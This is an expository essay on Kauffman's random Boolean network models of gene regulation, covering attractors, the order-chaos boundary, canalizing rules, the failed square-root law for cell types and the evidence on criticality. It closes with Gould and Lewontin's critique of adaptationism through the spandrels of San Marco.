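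Kauffman still called selection a major force in evolution, but he thought it may have needed some order to get started, because improvements cannot accumulate if any small change disrupts the whole system. He also interpreted each attractor as a cell type, and predicted that the number of cell types would grow as the square root of the number of genes.

The model leaves out signals from the environment, even though the lactose circuit exists to respond to them. Kauffman's 1969 paper justified this as a first step, arguing that one must understand an undisturbed system before adding outside influences. *Random Boolean Networks, Nk Networks* suggests that he probably never saw it as merely preliminary, since his later work emphasized internal dynamics even more.

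### A three-gene network

Kauffman's article *Antichaos and Adaptation* (1991) uses a network small enough to work out by hand. Its genes A, B and C follow these rules, where the dash marks the next state:

A′ = B AND C

B′ = A OR C

C′ = A OR B

Gene A turns on if both of the others are on. Genes B and C each turn on if at least one of their inputs is on. The network has eight possible states, written in the order ABC.

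| State | Next state | Attractor it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 000 |
| 001 | 010 | cycle 001–010 |
| 010 | 001 | cycle 001–010 |
| 011 | 111 | 111 |
| 100 | 011 | 111 |
| 101 | 011 | 111 |
| 110 | 011 | 111 |
| 111 | 111 | 111 |

The network has three attractors. Of its eight possible states, one leads to 000, two form a cycle between 001 and 010, and five lead to 111. If every starting state is equally likely, the network has a 62.5% chance of ending with all its genes on, even though 111 is only one of the three attractors.

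The attractors also differ in how well they survive a disturbance. If any one gene switches off in 111, the network returns to 111 within two steps, because B and C keep each other on whatever A does, and together they turn A on. Neither of the other attractors recovers from any change to a single gene. For example, switching on A in state 000 leads to 011 and then to 111.

The cycle exists only because all genes update at the same moment. If they update one at a time, starting from 001, the outcome depends on which gene changes first. If B updates first, it turns on and the network moves to 011, from which it can only reach 111. If C updates first, it turns off and the network moves to 000 and stays there. The two fixed points remain, but the cycle disappears. Borriello and Daniels (2021), in *The basis of easy controllability in Boolean networks*, note that updating genes at different times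 is more realistic but harder to treat mathematically. Some of the attractors in Kauffman's model may therefore exist only because its genes update simultaneously.

This network shows what attractors are, but it doesn't show why large random networks should be orderly, because someone chose its rules. Kauffman's claim is about how most networks behave when nobody designs them, so it requires an average over random wirings and rules.

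### Where order gives way to chaos

In *Random Networks of Automata* (1986), the physicists Bernard Derrida and Yves Pomeau found a simple way to calculate this average. They compared two copies of the same network that start in different states. If the copies become more alike, the network is orderly, because the effects of disturbances fade. If small differences grow, the network is chaotic.

Let d be the fraction of genes that differ between the copies, and let p be the chance that a given row of a rule contains a 1. We want the chance that a particular gene will differ at the next step.

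All K of its inputs are the same in both copies with probability (1−d)^K. In that case both copies use the same row of the gene's rule, and the gene has the same next state in both. Otherwise at least one input differs and the copies use different rows. The two rows contain different values if one holds a 1 and the other a 0, which has probability p(1−p) + (1−p)p = 2p(1−p). So the fraction of genes that differ at the next step is

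d′ = 2p(1−p) [1 − (1−d)^K]

When d is small, (1−d)^K is close to 1 − Kd, and the equation becomes

d′ ≈ 2p(1−p)K · d

In a network where each gene has K inputs and its rule outputs 1 with probability p, small differences die out if 2p(1−p)K is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. When 0 and 1 are equally likely, p is 1/2 and the expression equals K/2, so the boundary is at two inputs per gene.

With K = 2 the full equation simplifies to d′ = d − d²/2. Differences shrink, but more and more slowly. If half the genes differ at the start, about 13% still differ after ten steps and 7% after twenty-four.

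With K = 3, a difference in 1% of the genes grows by about half at each step and reaches 26% after ten steps. To find where it stops, set d′ equal to d:

2d = 1 − (1−d)³, which gives d² − 3d + 1 = 0, so d = (3 − √5)/2 ≈ 0.38

The copies end up differing in about 38% of their genes, whether they began almost identical or completely opposite. This contradicts part of the summary of Kauffman's 1969 paper, which attributes "great order and stability" to networks with two or three inputs per gene, because three is already too many if all rules are equally likely.

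Derrida and Pomeau compared their predictions with earlier simulations of 108 genes, which had measured how much a network changed between its 24th and 25th states.

| Inputs per gene | Predicted final difference | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.113 ± 0.097 |
| 3 | 0.382 | 0.37 ± 0.078 |
| 5 | 0.481 | 0.485 ± 0.047 |

The fit is good for three and five inputs. It looks poor for two inputs, where the prediction of zero is for the distant future. After 24 steps the equation gives about 0.07, which agrees with the measurement to well within its error. A small network can also settle into a cycle and keep changing forever.

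The calculation is exact for the first step from random states, but after that the states of the genes depend on the wiring and rules that produced them. Derrida and Pomeau avoided this problem by treating the network as if it received new random wiring and rules at every step. In *The Sciences of Complexity and "Origins of Order"*, Kauffman calls this an insight no biologist would have dared, because no genome behaves that way.

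The result is still credible because a gene's influence in a large random network usually passes through many other genes before it returns, so the neglected correlations should be weak. *Supercriticality of Annealed Approximations of Boolean Networks* (2010) also reports that Chatterjee and Durrett proved a transition at the same boundary in a version that keeps the wiring fixed and redraws only the rules.

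Marcus, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed points of Boolean networks with sparse connections*, also simulated networks of 1,500 genes with everything fixed. In their version, the number of inputs varies from gene to gene, and the boundary is at an average of two. With an average of 1.5, nearly all genes stopped changing, and the few that continued were in short loops or received inputs from them. With an average of three, a substantial fraction kept changing.

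Derrida and Pomeau's trick of changing the network's rules at every step can't predict the attractors, because such a network never settles into a repeating cycle. Their result supports Kauffman's claim that disturbances die out, but the number and length of the cycles need separate calculations.

Orderly networks don't have more fixed points, on average, than chaotic ones. When p is 1/2, each of the 2^N states has a 1 in 2^N chance of being its own successor, so the average is exactly one fixed point per network, for any number of inputs. In the simulations of Marcus and colleagues, the chaotic networks never reached a fixed point, although such networks can have them. The difference between order and chaos is whether networks reach their fixed points.

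### Frozen genes

Order spreads through these networks from genes that never change. When each gene has two inputs, 2 of the 16 possible rules are constant, one always giving 0 and the other always giving 1. About one gene in eight therefore freezes immediately, and these genes can freeze others. If one input of an AND gene is permanently off, the gene is too.

A short calculation shows how far this goes. Let f be the fraction of genes that have frozen so far. A gene with two frozen inputs must freeze. If only one input has frozen, two rows of the gene's rule remain in use, and they hold the same value half the time. If neither has frozen, the gene freezes only if its rule is constant, which has a chance of 1/8. Adding these up gives

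f′ = f² + f(1−f) + (1−f)²/8 = f + (1−f)²/8

The fraction of frozen genes keeps growing until it reaches 1, so in a very large network almost every gene freezes. With three inputs per gene instead of two, only 2 of the 256 possible rules are constant, and by the same calculation the fraction stops growing at about 1.2%.

*Scaling in critical random Boolean networks* similarly traces the frozen core, the genes that keep the same value on every attractor. It cites simulations by Socolar and Kauffman of networks with N genes, in which the number of genes outside this core grew as N^(2/3) and the number that determine the attractors grew only as N^(1/3). In a network of a million genes, these would be on the order of 10,000 and 100.

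Kauffman describes orderly networks as having a large, connected frozen region, with small islands of genes that keep switching on and off. A disturbance on one island cannot cross the frozen region to reach another. As the number of inputs per gene rises, the frozen region breaks up and the islands merge into one large active region.

### Canalizing rules

A network's rules matter as much as the number of inputs per gene. With two inputs per gene, each gene is on average an input to two others, so switching one gene could affect two more. *Random Boolean Networks* (Drossel, 2007) works out how the number actually affected depends on those genes' rules.

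| Type of rule | How many of the 16 | Average number of genes changed by switching one |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 | 0 |
| Copies or inverts one input | 4 | 1 |
| AND, OR and similar rules | 8 | 1 |
| XOR (on if exactly one input is on) and its opposite | 2 | 2 |

An AND gene responds to a change in one input only if the other is on, which is true half the time, while an XOR gene always responds. Across all 16 rules, switching one gene changes an average of exactly one other, which is why networks with two inputs per gene lie on the boundary.

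Removing just two of the 16 rules can upset this balance. Without the two constant rules, the average rises to 16/14, or about 1.14, and the networks become chaotic. If XOR and its opposite are removed instead, the average falls to 12/14, or about 0.86, and the networks become orderly.

A rule is canalizing if at least one input has a value that fixes the output, whatever the other inputs are. AND is canalizing because a single 0 makes the output 0. XOR is not canalizing because its output always depends on both inputs. Of the 16 two-input rules, 14 are canalizing, including the two constant ones. The share falls to 120 of 256 with three inputs and to 3,514 of 65,536, or about 5%, with four.

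In *Behavior of Gene Nets*, Kauffman attributes the order in two-input networks to canalizing rules. He adds that virtually all the genes whose regulation biologists then understood appeared to follow such rules when treated as simply on or off. If that holds generally, real networks could be orderly even with more than two inputs per gene.

Suppose each gene has one canalizing input, which settles the output half the time, and a random rule applies the rest of the time. Switching the canalizing input changes the output with probability 1/2. Switching any other input changes it with probability only 1/4, because half the time the canalizing input has already decided the matter. On average, switching one gene therefore changes

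1/2 + (K−1)/4

others. This equals 1 when K is 3, so the boundary moves from two inputs to three. By comparison, ordinary random rules with three inputs give 1.5.

Canalizing rules don't guarantee order, however. In Drossel's example, every gene in a large network has two inputs and follows the NAND rule, which is canalizing and gives 0 only if both inputs are 1. If a fraction b of the genes is on, the fraction on at the next step is 1 − b². The network could stay at b ≈ 0.618, but any small departure grows until all the genes switch on and off together and none is frozen.

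*The properties of attractors of canalyzing random Boolean networks* found that networks of canalizing rules at the boundary have a frozen core but don't have fewer and shorter attractors than other networks there, contrary to another long-held belief among researchers.

### Typical of which networks?

Kauffman reasoned that if nearly all the networks in an ensemble are orderly, an orderly organism with the same features needs no special explanation. *Random Boolean Networks, Nk Networks* adds that a network without the typical behaviour is rare and has probably been engineered or selected to avoid it.

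In *Attractors of a Random Networked Dynamical System Have Something to Say about Life*, Jain places this approach in a tradition from physics. Ludwig Boltzmann and Josiah Willard Gibbs predicted the behaviour of matter by assuming that all microscopic arrangements with the same energy, volume and number of particles are equally probable. In the 1950s Eugene Wigner used tables of random numbers to predict the spacing of energy levels in atomic nuclei, whose individual levels were too complicated to calculate. In both cases the averages agreed with experiment.

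Physicists can defend their choice of ensemble by pointing to that agreement. Kauffman's choice is more open to question, and his result depends on it. In very large networks almost every member of an ensemble behaves alike, so order is close to certain on one side of the boundary and chaos on the other. We therefore can't predict whether a random network will be orderly without knowing K, p and which rules are allowed.

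When p is far from 0.5, most rows of a rule contain the same value, so the rule is less sensitive to its inputs because two different rows will probably agree. The boundary between order and chaos lies at K = 1/[2p(1−p)], where K is the number of inputs per gene. When p is 0.9, networks stay orderly with up to five inputs per gene. With ten inputs, p has to be above about 0.95 or below about 0.05. Order at such extreme values of p is less surprising than order among Kauffman's light bulbs, because about 95% of the genes are in the same state at any time.

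The choice of rules can decide the outcome even when K stays at 2. If every gene follows AND, almost all random starting states soon lead to every gene being off. If every gene follows XOR, small differences double at each step and the network is chaotic. Marcus and colleagues also studied networks in which a gene turns on only if at least two of its inputs are on. These networks undergo an abrupt transition, unlike the gradual one in Kauffman's model.

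*Boolean Dynamics with Random Couplings* argues that a network's behaviour also depends significantly on how its connections are laid out, for example on whether the genes sit on a regular grid. Other random Boolean networks use rules taken from models of neurons, and artificial neural networks with random parameters have a similar transition between order and chaos.

The largest assumption is that K, the number of inputs to each gene, is small. Suppose instead that each gene in a network of ten can take input from all ten, and that we count every possible rule equally. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ rules with ten inputs, a number with more than 300 digits, and at most 720 of them depend on two inputs or fewer. Almost all of these networks are chaotic, so order is typical only after we exclude nearly all the networks that are mathematically possible.

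Kauffman attributed the small number of inputs per gene to chemistry, because a molecule that regulates a gene must bind to a specific place. He thought the simplicity of molecules also favored simple rules. On this view, the order in a cell may be a large-scale consequence of how its molecules fit together.

But mutations can add or remove binding sites, so the number of inputs per gene can evolve. If chemistry keeps that number low, the order arises without selection. If networks with many inputs arise regularly and selection removes them because they are chaotic, then selection is responsible for the order, and the model shows only that selection could produce it easily. The mathematics of random networks is the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require measuring how often mutations add inputs and what happens to the organisms that carry them.

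## How Kauffman's predictions about cells and genes fared

Kauffman's idea that each cell type is an attractor led to predictions that biologists could check by counting. The idea would explain why nerve cells and liver cells stay different for decades although they carry the same genes. According to Gros's *Complex and Adaptive Dynamical Systems* (2008), it was revolutionary in 1969.

In Kauffman's simulations, the number of attractors in networks with two inputs per gene grew as the square root of the number of genes. Biologists used to think that humans had about 100,000 genes, so this square-root rule predicted √100,000 ≈ 316 human cell types (Kauffman rounded up to 317). Biologists had counted roughly 250.

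Kauffman applied the same law to the length of the cycles. The chemist Ilya Prigogine reviewed Kauffman's book *At Home in the Universe* in *Life's expectancy* (Times Higher Education, 1996). He reported that the time cells take to divide also seems to grow roughly as the square root of the number of genes, from bacteria to humans. He called the result interesting, "coincidence or not".

The match with human cell types depended on a gene count that was far too high. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, for which the square-root law predicts only 141 cell types. The count of cell types has meanwhile risen to between a few hundred and several thousand, depending on how finely biologists divide cells by gene activity. Under the same law, 250 cell types would require 62,500 genes, and 3,000 would require nine million.

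Defenders of the law can choose other numbers. *Robustness in Regulatory Interaction Networks* compares the 148 cell types that the law predicts for 22,000 human genes with about 200 tissues. It also cites a 12-gene model of the thale cress flower, which has four kinds of organ, close to the law's prediction of √12 ≈ 3.5. But researchers chose those 12 genes because they help make the four organs. The whole plant has about 27,000 genes, for which the law predicts 164 cell types.

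### How the square-root law fell

The law was also wrong about the model itself. Finding every attractor of a large network would mean following all 2^N of its states, which is impossible, so Kauffman started each network from up to 200 random states and counted the different attractors it reached.

This method misses attractors with small basins. If a basin contains a share b of all states, n random starts miss it with probability (1−b)^n. With 200 starts, the search misses an attractor 82% of the time if its basin holds one state in a thousand, and almost always if it holds one in a million.

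Samuelsson and Troein (2003), in *The Number of Attractors in Kauffman Networks*, showed that the number of attractors found depends heavily on how many starting states are tried. They simulated a thousand networks of each size, up to about 10,000 genes, and tried between 100 and 100,000 starting states per network. With 100 starting states, the number of attractors found closely followed the square root of the number of genes. With more, it grew much faster. Kauffman had already changed his mind by then, because he and Joshua Socolar had found faster-than-linear growth.

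Samuelsson and Troein also proved that the average number of attractors grows faster than any power of N. Their proof extends the argument that a random network has one fixed point on average. In a cycle of L steps, every gene repeats a pattern L steps long, such as on, off, off. If we treat each pattern as a single state, the cycle becomes a kind of fixed point, and we can count such cycles in a similar way.

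The count depends on how many different rhythms are possible. Two patterns have the same rhythm if you can turn one into the other by shifting it, swapping on and off, or both. A three-step cycle allows six patterns that aren't constant, and all six have the same rhythm as "on, off, off". A five-step cycle allows 30 such patterns, which form three rhythms of ten patterns each. When the number of steps, L, is an odd prime, there are (2^(L−1) − 1)/L rhythms. In large networks, the count grows as a power of N, and each rhythm adds one third to the exponent.

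| Cycle length | Rhythms | Average number of such cycles grows as |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | N^(1/3) |
| 5 | 3 | N |
| 7 | 9 | N³ |
| 11 | 93 | N³¹ |

Doubling the number of genes therefore multiplies the average number of seven-step cycles by eight. The total number of cycles grows faster than any power of N, because for every power there is some cycle length whose count overtakes it as N grows.

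Fink and Sheldon (2023), in *Number of attractors in the critical Kauffman model is exponential*, obtained an exact growth rate for the number of attractors in a simpler network on the boundary between order and chaos, where each gene has one input. Tracing the inputs backwards from any gene leads to a loop, so the network consists of loops with branches growing out of them. The genes in the loops copy or invert their input, and they alone determine the attractors. If there are m of these genes, they have 2^m states, so the network has at most 2^m attractors.

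Fink and Sheldon calculated how likely each value of m is and averaged over all networks. The average number of attractors grows as (2/√e)^N, or about 1.213^N, so each additional gene increases it by about 21%. They suspect that the number also grows exponentially in networks with two inputs per gene, but their proof doesn't cover that case.

This average is a poor guide to a typical network. In a network of 1,000 genes, about 40 are in loops on average, and a network with 40 genes in loops can have at most about a trillion attractors. The formulas put the average number of attractors above 10⁵⁰ because networks with about half their genes in loops contribute nearly all of the total, although fewer than one network in 10⁶⁰ has 500 or more genes in loops. The square-root law still fails for ordinary networks. One with 40 genes in loops has more than a million attractors, while √1,000 is about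 32.

One could defend Kauffman's original count on the grounds that a cell is unlikely to end up in an attractor with a tiny basin, and a small sample finds mostly attractors with large basins. But the square root appears with 100 starts and disappears with 1,000, so this defence depends on how many starting states real development uses. It also depends on which ones, since an embryo doesn't begin from a random state of its genes.

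### When genes update one at a time

Many of the extra attractors, like the cycle in the three-gene network, depend on simultaneous updating. Suppose ten genes form a ring and each copies the gene behind it. If they all update together, any pattern of on and off travels round the ring forever. Patterns that are rotations of one another belong to the same cycle, which leaves 108 attractors.

When the genes update one at a time in random order, the two ends of each run of "on" genes move at different speeds. Eventually one end catches the other and the run disappears, or the run spreads round the whole ring. The ring ends up with all ten genes on or all ten off, so it has two attractors instead of 108.

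In *Stable and unstable attractors in Boolean networks*, Klemm and Bornholdt separated attractors that survive small changes in timing from those that don't. The stable attractors had much larger basins than the unstable ones, and their number grew less than linearly with the number of genes. In *The dynamics of critical Kauffman networks under asynchronous stochastic update*, Greil and Drossel (2005) showed that if genes with two inputs update at random times, the number of attractors grows only as a power of the number of genes. They wrote that this restored Kauffman's original claim, though for a different model.

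Rozum, Gómez Tejeda Zañudo and colleagues (2021), in *Parity and time reversal elucidate both decision-making in empirical models*, developed a faster way to find attractors. It looks for groups of genes that hold one another's states fixed and so permanently confine the network to some of its possible states. They used it to study networks of up to 16,384 genes, 80 times as many as before. The number of attractors grew as N^0.12, where N is the number of genes, with an uncertainty of 0.05 in the exponent. At that rate, a network with 20 times as many genes has only about 43% more attractors, whereas Kauffman's square-root law would give it four and a half times as many.

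The idea that cell types are attractors doesn't depend on any of these laws. In 2005 Sui Huang and colleagues used each of two chemicals to turn human leukaemia cells into neutrophils, a kind of white blood cell. Gene activity in the two groups of cells followed different paths at first but later converged. We would expect this if the neutrophil is an attractor. But a network shaped by natural selection can have attractors just as a random one can, so the experiment supports Kauffman's idea that cell types are attractors, but not his explanation of where the order came from.

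### Are real gene networks on the boundary?

Kauffman also conjectured that real gene networks are critical, meaning they lie at or near the boundary between order and chaos. A very orderly network would fail to respond to signals that the cell needs, and in a chaotic one any small disturbance would change the cell. Researchers usually test this conjecture with the network's sensitivity, which is the average number of genes that change when one gene is switched. The sensitivity equals 1 at the boundary.

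Balleza, Alvarez-Buylla and colleagues, including Kauffman, estimated this number for five organisms in *Critical Dynamics in Genetic Regulatory Networks* (2008). They simulated each network from pairs of slightly different states, using 20,000 disturbances of each size, and measured how the difference between the two states changed in one step.

| Network | Genes | Rules | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
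| Thale cress, flower development | 15 | Known | 1.127 |
| Fruit fly, body segments | 60 | Known | 0.914 |
| *Bacillus subtilis*, a bacterium | 830 | Random | 0.826 |
| *E. coli* | 1,481 | Random | 1.028 |
| Baker's yeast | 3,459 | Random | 1.036 |

They concluded that all five networks are close to critical, but the differences between them would compound over time. If these rates continued for ten steps, a small disturbance would shrink to about 15% of its size in *Bacillus subtilis* and more than triple in thale cress.

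The random rules are a bigger problem. For the three largest networks, biologists knew many of the connections but almost none of the rules. Balleza and colleagues therefore drew the rules at random after using measurements of gene activity to estimate how often a rule outputs 1. For *E. coli* the estimate was 0.576, based on 264 rows of the rules.

With random rules, sensitivity depends only on that estimate and the number of inputs. The formula from Derrida and Pomeau's calculation, 2p(1−p)K, gives 1.028 if *E. coli* genes have an average of about 2.1 inputs. The result therefore mainly reflects the fact that the database listed about two regulators per gene. If biologists found one more regulator for every gene, the same method would give about 1.5, well into the chaotic range. Balleza and colleagues varied the share of canalizing rules and found that it made little difference, but that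 test doesn't correct for any connections missing from the database.

In *The regulatory network of E. coli metabolism as a Boolean dynamical system*, Samal and Jain (2008) modeled 583 genes that control the metabolism of *E. coli*, together with 96 nutrients and other substances outside the cell. They took the genes' real rules from a database. They then started the network from 10,000 random states in each of 93 growth media. In each medium, all the starting states led to a single fixed point within four steps. In a version with more feedback, at least 562 of the 583 genes still froze.

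This network is deep in the ordered regime, yet a change of medium could switch as many as 145 genes. The network has few loops, so signals from outside pass down through it and then stop. This kind of order doesn't require few inputs per gene or a lucky mixture of rules. It also lets the cell respond to its surroundings, which Kauffman left out of his model, without being near the edge of chaos.

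Evidence from yeast doesn't depend on guessing the rules. Researchers delete one gene, count how many others change their activity, and repeat this for many genes. Each set of changes is called an "avalanche". Bornholdt and Kauffman report in *Ensembles, Dynamics, and Cell Types* (2019) that two groups found that the number of avalanches falls as the 1.5th power of their size, so an avalanche ten times as large is about 32 times as rare. Theory predicts this for a critical network. Data from a newer set of 1,200 mutants suggested that yeast is slightly on the ordered side of critical. However, deleting a gene is a permanent change, while the theory is about a brief disturbance, and the measured size of an avalanche depends on how large a change in activity researchers count.

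### Models with known rules

Biologists have also published many Boolean models of particular processes, such as cell division, with rules based on experiments. In *Logic and connectivity jointly determine criticality in biological gene regulatory networks*, Daniels and colleagues (2018) examined 67 of these models and found them all close to critical. The average number of inputs and the share of 1s in the rules, which determine whether Kauffman's random networks are critical, could not explain this alone. It also depended on which rules went with which connections.

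Park, Costa and colleagues (2023) studied 72 models from a public database and reached the opposite conclusion in *Models of Cell Processes are Far from the Edge of Chaos*. Their main objection concerned source nodes, which represent conditions outside the model, such as the presence of a hormone, and keep whatever value they start with. If someone switches a source node, it stays switched, so the disturbance never dies out. Source nodes were present in 63 of the 72 models, but most random networks have none.

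Source nodes can make an orderly network look critical. Suppose a model has 20 components, five of them source nodes. Switching a source node leaves two components different after one step, the node itself and one other. Switching one of the other 15 components leaves an average of two thirds of a component different. The average over all 20 is 1, but the sensitivity to internal disturbances is only 0.67.

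Park and colleagues found the same effect in the real models. The sensitivities clustered around 1, as in earlier work, when they switched all components, but most fell well below 1 when they left out the source nodes. In a model of gut bacteria, the sensitivity dropped from about 1 to 0.39. A few models were exceptions, such as one of the thale cress cell cycle, whose sensitivity was above 1.2.

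They also followed the disturbances for thousands of steps. In very large random networks, the first step predicts whether a disturbance will eventually spread, but in these models it predicted this poorly. Most internal disturbances died out. Some only shifted the timing of a cycle, so two cells would go through the same stages at different times. A simple comparison of the two copies counts this as a lasting difference, although it may have no biological importance.

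The dispute continues. In *A meta-analysis of Boolean network models reveals design principles*, Kadelka and colleagues (2024) assembled what they describe as the most extensive database so far of Boolean models of gene networks. They concluded that gene networks do operate close to the edge of chaos, as a compromise between stability and adaptability. In a 2020 version of the paper, they acknowledged that nobody can test whether the published models are representative, since biologists study some processes and species much more than others.

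I think Park and colleagues make the stronger case about individual processes, because they measured what eventually happens to a disturbance. But each model covers only one part of a cell. Park and colleagues acknowledge that orderly parts could form a critical whole when connected, and no existing model is large enough to test this.

### Is selection too weak to change the typical network?

Kauffman's inference from the ensemble to the organism also depends on selection being too weak to keep organisms away from what is typical. He supported this premise in two ways.

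Mutation can stop selection from preserving a useful but untypical network. Suppose such a network depends on 10,000 connections, which together raise an organism's fitness by 10%. Each connection then adds one part in 100,000 to fitness. If mutation breaks each connection at a rate of one in 100,000 per generation, selection removes the damage no faster than mutation causes it. The connections gradually decay, and the network drifts back towards a typical form.

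The other concerns the shape of fitness landscapes. In 1987 Kauffman and Simon Levin published a second model with N genes and K interactions, which *Random Boolean Networks, Nk Networks* warns is often confused with the first. Each gene in this model comes in two fixed variants rather than switching on and off, and its contribution to fitness depends on its own variant and those of K other genes. The contributions are random numbers, and selection favors combinations with a high total.

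When K is 0, each gene has one best variant, whichever variants the other genes have. The landscape has a single peak, and a population can climb it one gene at a time. When K is N−1, changing any gene changes every gene's contribution to fitness, so neighbouring genotypes have unrelated fitness. A genotype is a peak if it is fitter than all N of its neighbours, and the chance of that is 1/(N+1). The landscape therefore has about 2^N/(N+1) peaks. With 20 genes, that is about 50,000, and a climbing population gets stuck on one of them.

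These peaks also get lower as the number of genes grows. If each gene contributes between 0 and 1 and fitness is the average of the contributions, an average genotype scores 0.5. A typical peak scores about 0.64 with 10 genes, 0.57 with 100 and 0.53 with 1,000. So in a large system where every gene affects every other, selection ends up with a genotype barely better than average, which Kauffman called a complexity catastrophe.

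Neither argument shows that selection is too weak in real cells. The mutation argument assumes that thousands of connections all matter equally and only slightly, but selection can easily preserve a few connections that matter a lot. The catastrophe in the landscapes comes from averaging many unrelated random numbers. It mostly disappears when each gene interacts with only a few others, and Kauffman himself argued that genes have few inputs.

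The inference is especially doubtful for order itself. If a chaotic network would make a cell lose its identity after any small disturbance, chaos is probably fatal, and selection against it would be strong.

### Selection can also produce criticality

Torres-Sosa, Huang and Aldana (2012), in *Criticality Is an Emergent Property of Genetic Networks that Exhibit Evolvability*, simulated selection on the networks. They began with 1,000 random networks of ten genes each. Mutations added and removed binding sites, which changed the connections and the rules. Every 2,000 generations, each network gained a copy of one of its genes, and the copy then mutated separately. The networks grew to as many as 100 genes this way.

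Selection had two parts. If a mutation changed any of a network's existing attractors, even by a single gene, the simulation removed that network. Among the survivors, those with more varied gene activity in their attractors left more copies. Torres-Sosa and colleagues intended this to represent organisms that keep their existing traits while gaining new ones.

These criteria did not include sensitivity, yet the whole population evolved towards criticality. Orderly networks kept their attractors but rarely gained new ones, while chaotic networks gained new attractors but lost the old ones. The networks also developed a few genes that controlled many others, as real gene networks do. The selection was much stricter than anything in nature, where a mutation can alter a cell type slightly without killing the organism. But the simulation shows that selection can move networks to the boundary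 between order and chaos, whatever ensemble they started from.

If real networks are critical, that is a problem for the ensemble inference, because critical networks lie on a thin boundary. A network with an arbitrary number of inputs and an arbitrary share of 1s in its rules will almost certainly fall on one side or the other. Something has to bring networks to the boundary and keep them there, and advocates of criticality usually say that evolution did. *Attractor-Specific and Common Expression Values in Random Boolean Network Models* (Villani, D'Addese and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the Criticality Principle. Kauffman co-wrote the paper, so he now relies on selection to explain a property of the networks he first used to argue that order needs no selection. The paper also states the ensemble inference more cautiously, saying that evolved networks "might" share some of the generic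 properties.

Kadelka and colleagues found direct evidence that real networks differ from random ones. Real rules are highly canalizing, and some small patterns of connections are far more common, and others far rarer, than expected by chance. A defender can add these features to the definition of the ensemble. The new ensemble will fit better, but organisms may have these features because of selection.

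Around 2004, in *Understanding genetic regulatory networks*, Kauffman described random Boolean networks as first crude models. He still identified cell types with attractors and thought that substantial evidence placed real cells in the ordered regime, but he now wanted to find out which ensemble of networks resembles real cells. In a related proposal from 2004, he suggested measuring features such as the sizes of avalanches in living cells and adjusting the ensemble until its features matched. An ensemble chosen this way can predict other features of cells, but it can't show that their order came without selection, because the measured cells had already evolved.

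## Spandrels and other by-products of selection

Kauffman looked for order that selection had not created. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin drew attention to traits that spread because selection favoured something else. They accused their colleagues of overlooking such traits and inventing a use for every part of an organism.

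### The mosaics of San Marco

The central dome of St Mark's in Venice stands on four round arches. Where two neighbouring arches meet at right angles, they leave a tapering triangular space, which Gould and Lewontin call a spandrel. Each spandrel has a mosaic of an evangelist and, below him, a man who represents a biblical river and pours water from a pitcher.

Anyone who puts a dome on four arches gets four triangles, and Gould and Lewontin say the artists used the space they found. The pictures of the four evangelists fit the triangles so well that a visitor might think the architect made the triangles to hold them. The triangles even influenced the dome above them. Its mosaics follow a fourfold plan, although a round dome has no natural division into quarters.

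Gould and Lewontin chose a building as their example because readers have no theory of architecture to defend. Gould later said in *The Pattern of Life's History* that an example from biology would have put strict Darwinians on their guard.

Gould and Lewontin thought biologists often make the visitor's mistake. An adaptationist divides an organism into traits and explains each as the best design for some function. If a trait turns out to be poorly designed, the adaptationist calls it a compromise that benefits the whole organism. Gould and Lewontin compared this reasoning to that of Dr Pangloss in Voltaire's *Candide*, who believes that noses exist to carry spectacles.

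### When one story fails, try another

Their most detailed example is an experiment on mountain bluebirds. In 1976 David Barash put a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs while the resident males were away. He did this once before the females laid their eggs and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. The first time, the returning males attacked the model and were aggressive towards their mates. After that, they attacked the model less and almost ignored the females. Barash reasoned that a male has most to fear from a rival before the eggs are laid, because afterwards he can be fairly confident that they are his.

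Gould and Lewontin suggested that the males had simply learned that the model was a fake. Barash could have tested this by showing the model to some males for the first time after the eggs were laid, but he didn't.

Another group repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds, and the males did not attack their mates at any stage. The researchers suggested that replacement females might be scarce in this species and plentiful in the one Barash studied, so an eastern male that drove his mate away would struggle to replace her. They didn't conclude that Barash's explanation was wrong, so they were now using selection to explain both the aggression and its absence.

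The philosopher Amundson points out that Gould and Lewontin were objecting to what biologists do after rejecting an adaptive hypothesis. Biologists propose another of the same kind, so they never test the belief that the trait is an adaptation of some sort. Gould and Lewontin weren't calling the individual hypotheses untestable.

### Five alternatives to adaptation

Gould and Lewontin listed other ways in which a trait can arise.

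1. It can spread by chance. Luck also eliminates most useful mutations. One that raises fitness by 1% has only about a 2% chance of becoming established.
2. It can come with another trait that selection favours. Some mites, flies and beetles that feed on short-lived fungi reproduce while they are still larvae. Selection probably favoured fast reproduction, and the larval anatomy of the mothers came with it.
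3. Selection and a good fit to the environment can occur separately. A mutation that doubles the number of eggs will spread, but if food is limited, the extra young die and the species is no better adapted. Conversely, genetically identical corals in one colony can grow into different shapes that suit the local currents, without any selection between those shapes.
4. Several solutions can work equally well. On windy coasts in the Bahamas, the land snail *Cerion* has a white, thick, squat shell. It has two ways of becoming white, two of becoming thick and three of becoming squat, and all 12 combinations exist. History may be the only reason why one island has one combination and another island has a different one.
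5. Organisms can find a use for something they already have. If blushing turns out to attract mates, that won't explain why blood is red.

Mayr, one of the founders of modern evolutionary theory, objected that all of these alternatives ultimately depend on natural selection. This doesn't hold for chance, but it is largely true of by-products, because selection first has to favour the trait that produces them. The by-product argument is therefore less radical than Kauffman's or Goodwin's, since it is compatible with selection being the main driver of evolution, even if selection did not favour every trait that spread.

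The palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher supplied one of the paper's best biological cases. Many clams and other shellfish have a pattern of diverging lines, which can appear as ribs, grooves, colours or differences in the shell's mineral. In most species it seems useless. Some of the coloured clams live buried in sediment, and others have an outer layer so thick that it hides the colours. But in the clam *Corculum cardissa* the pattern forms translucent windows that let light reach the algae living inside the clam.

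Seilacher also noticed that the shell pattern varies much less where it appears to have a function. This suggests that selection refined a pattern that growth had already produced. He didn't know how the shells made the pattern, although simple computer models could generate something similar.

### Origin and later use

*The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype* (Gould, 1997) defines spandrels as necessary by-products of some other decision in design. Gould's favourite later example was the umbilicus of a snail's shell, a hollow that can form because the snail builds its shell by winding a tube around an axis. A few species keep their eggs in it.

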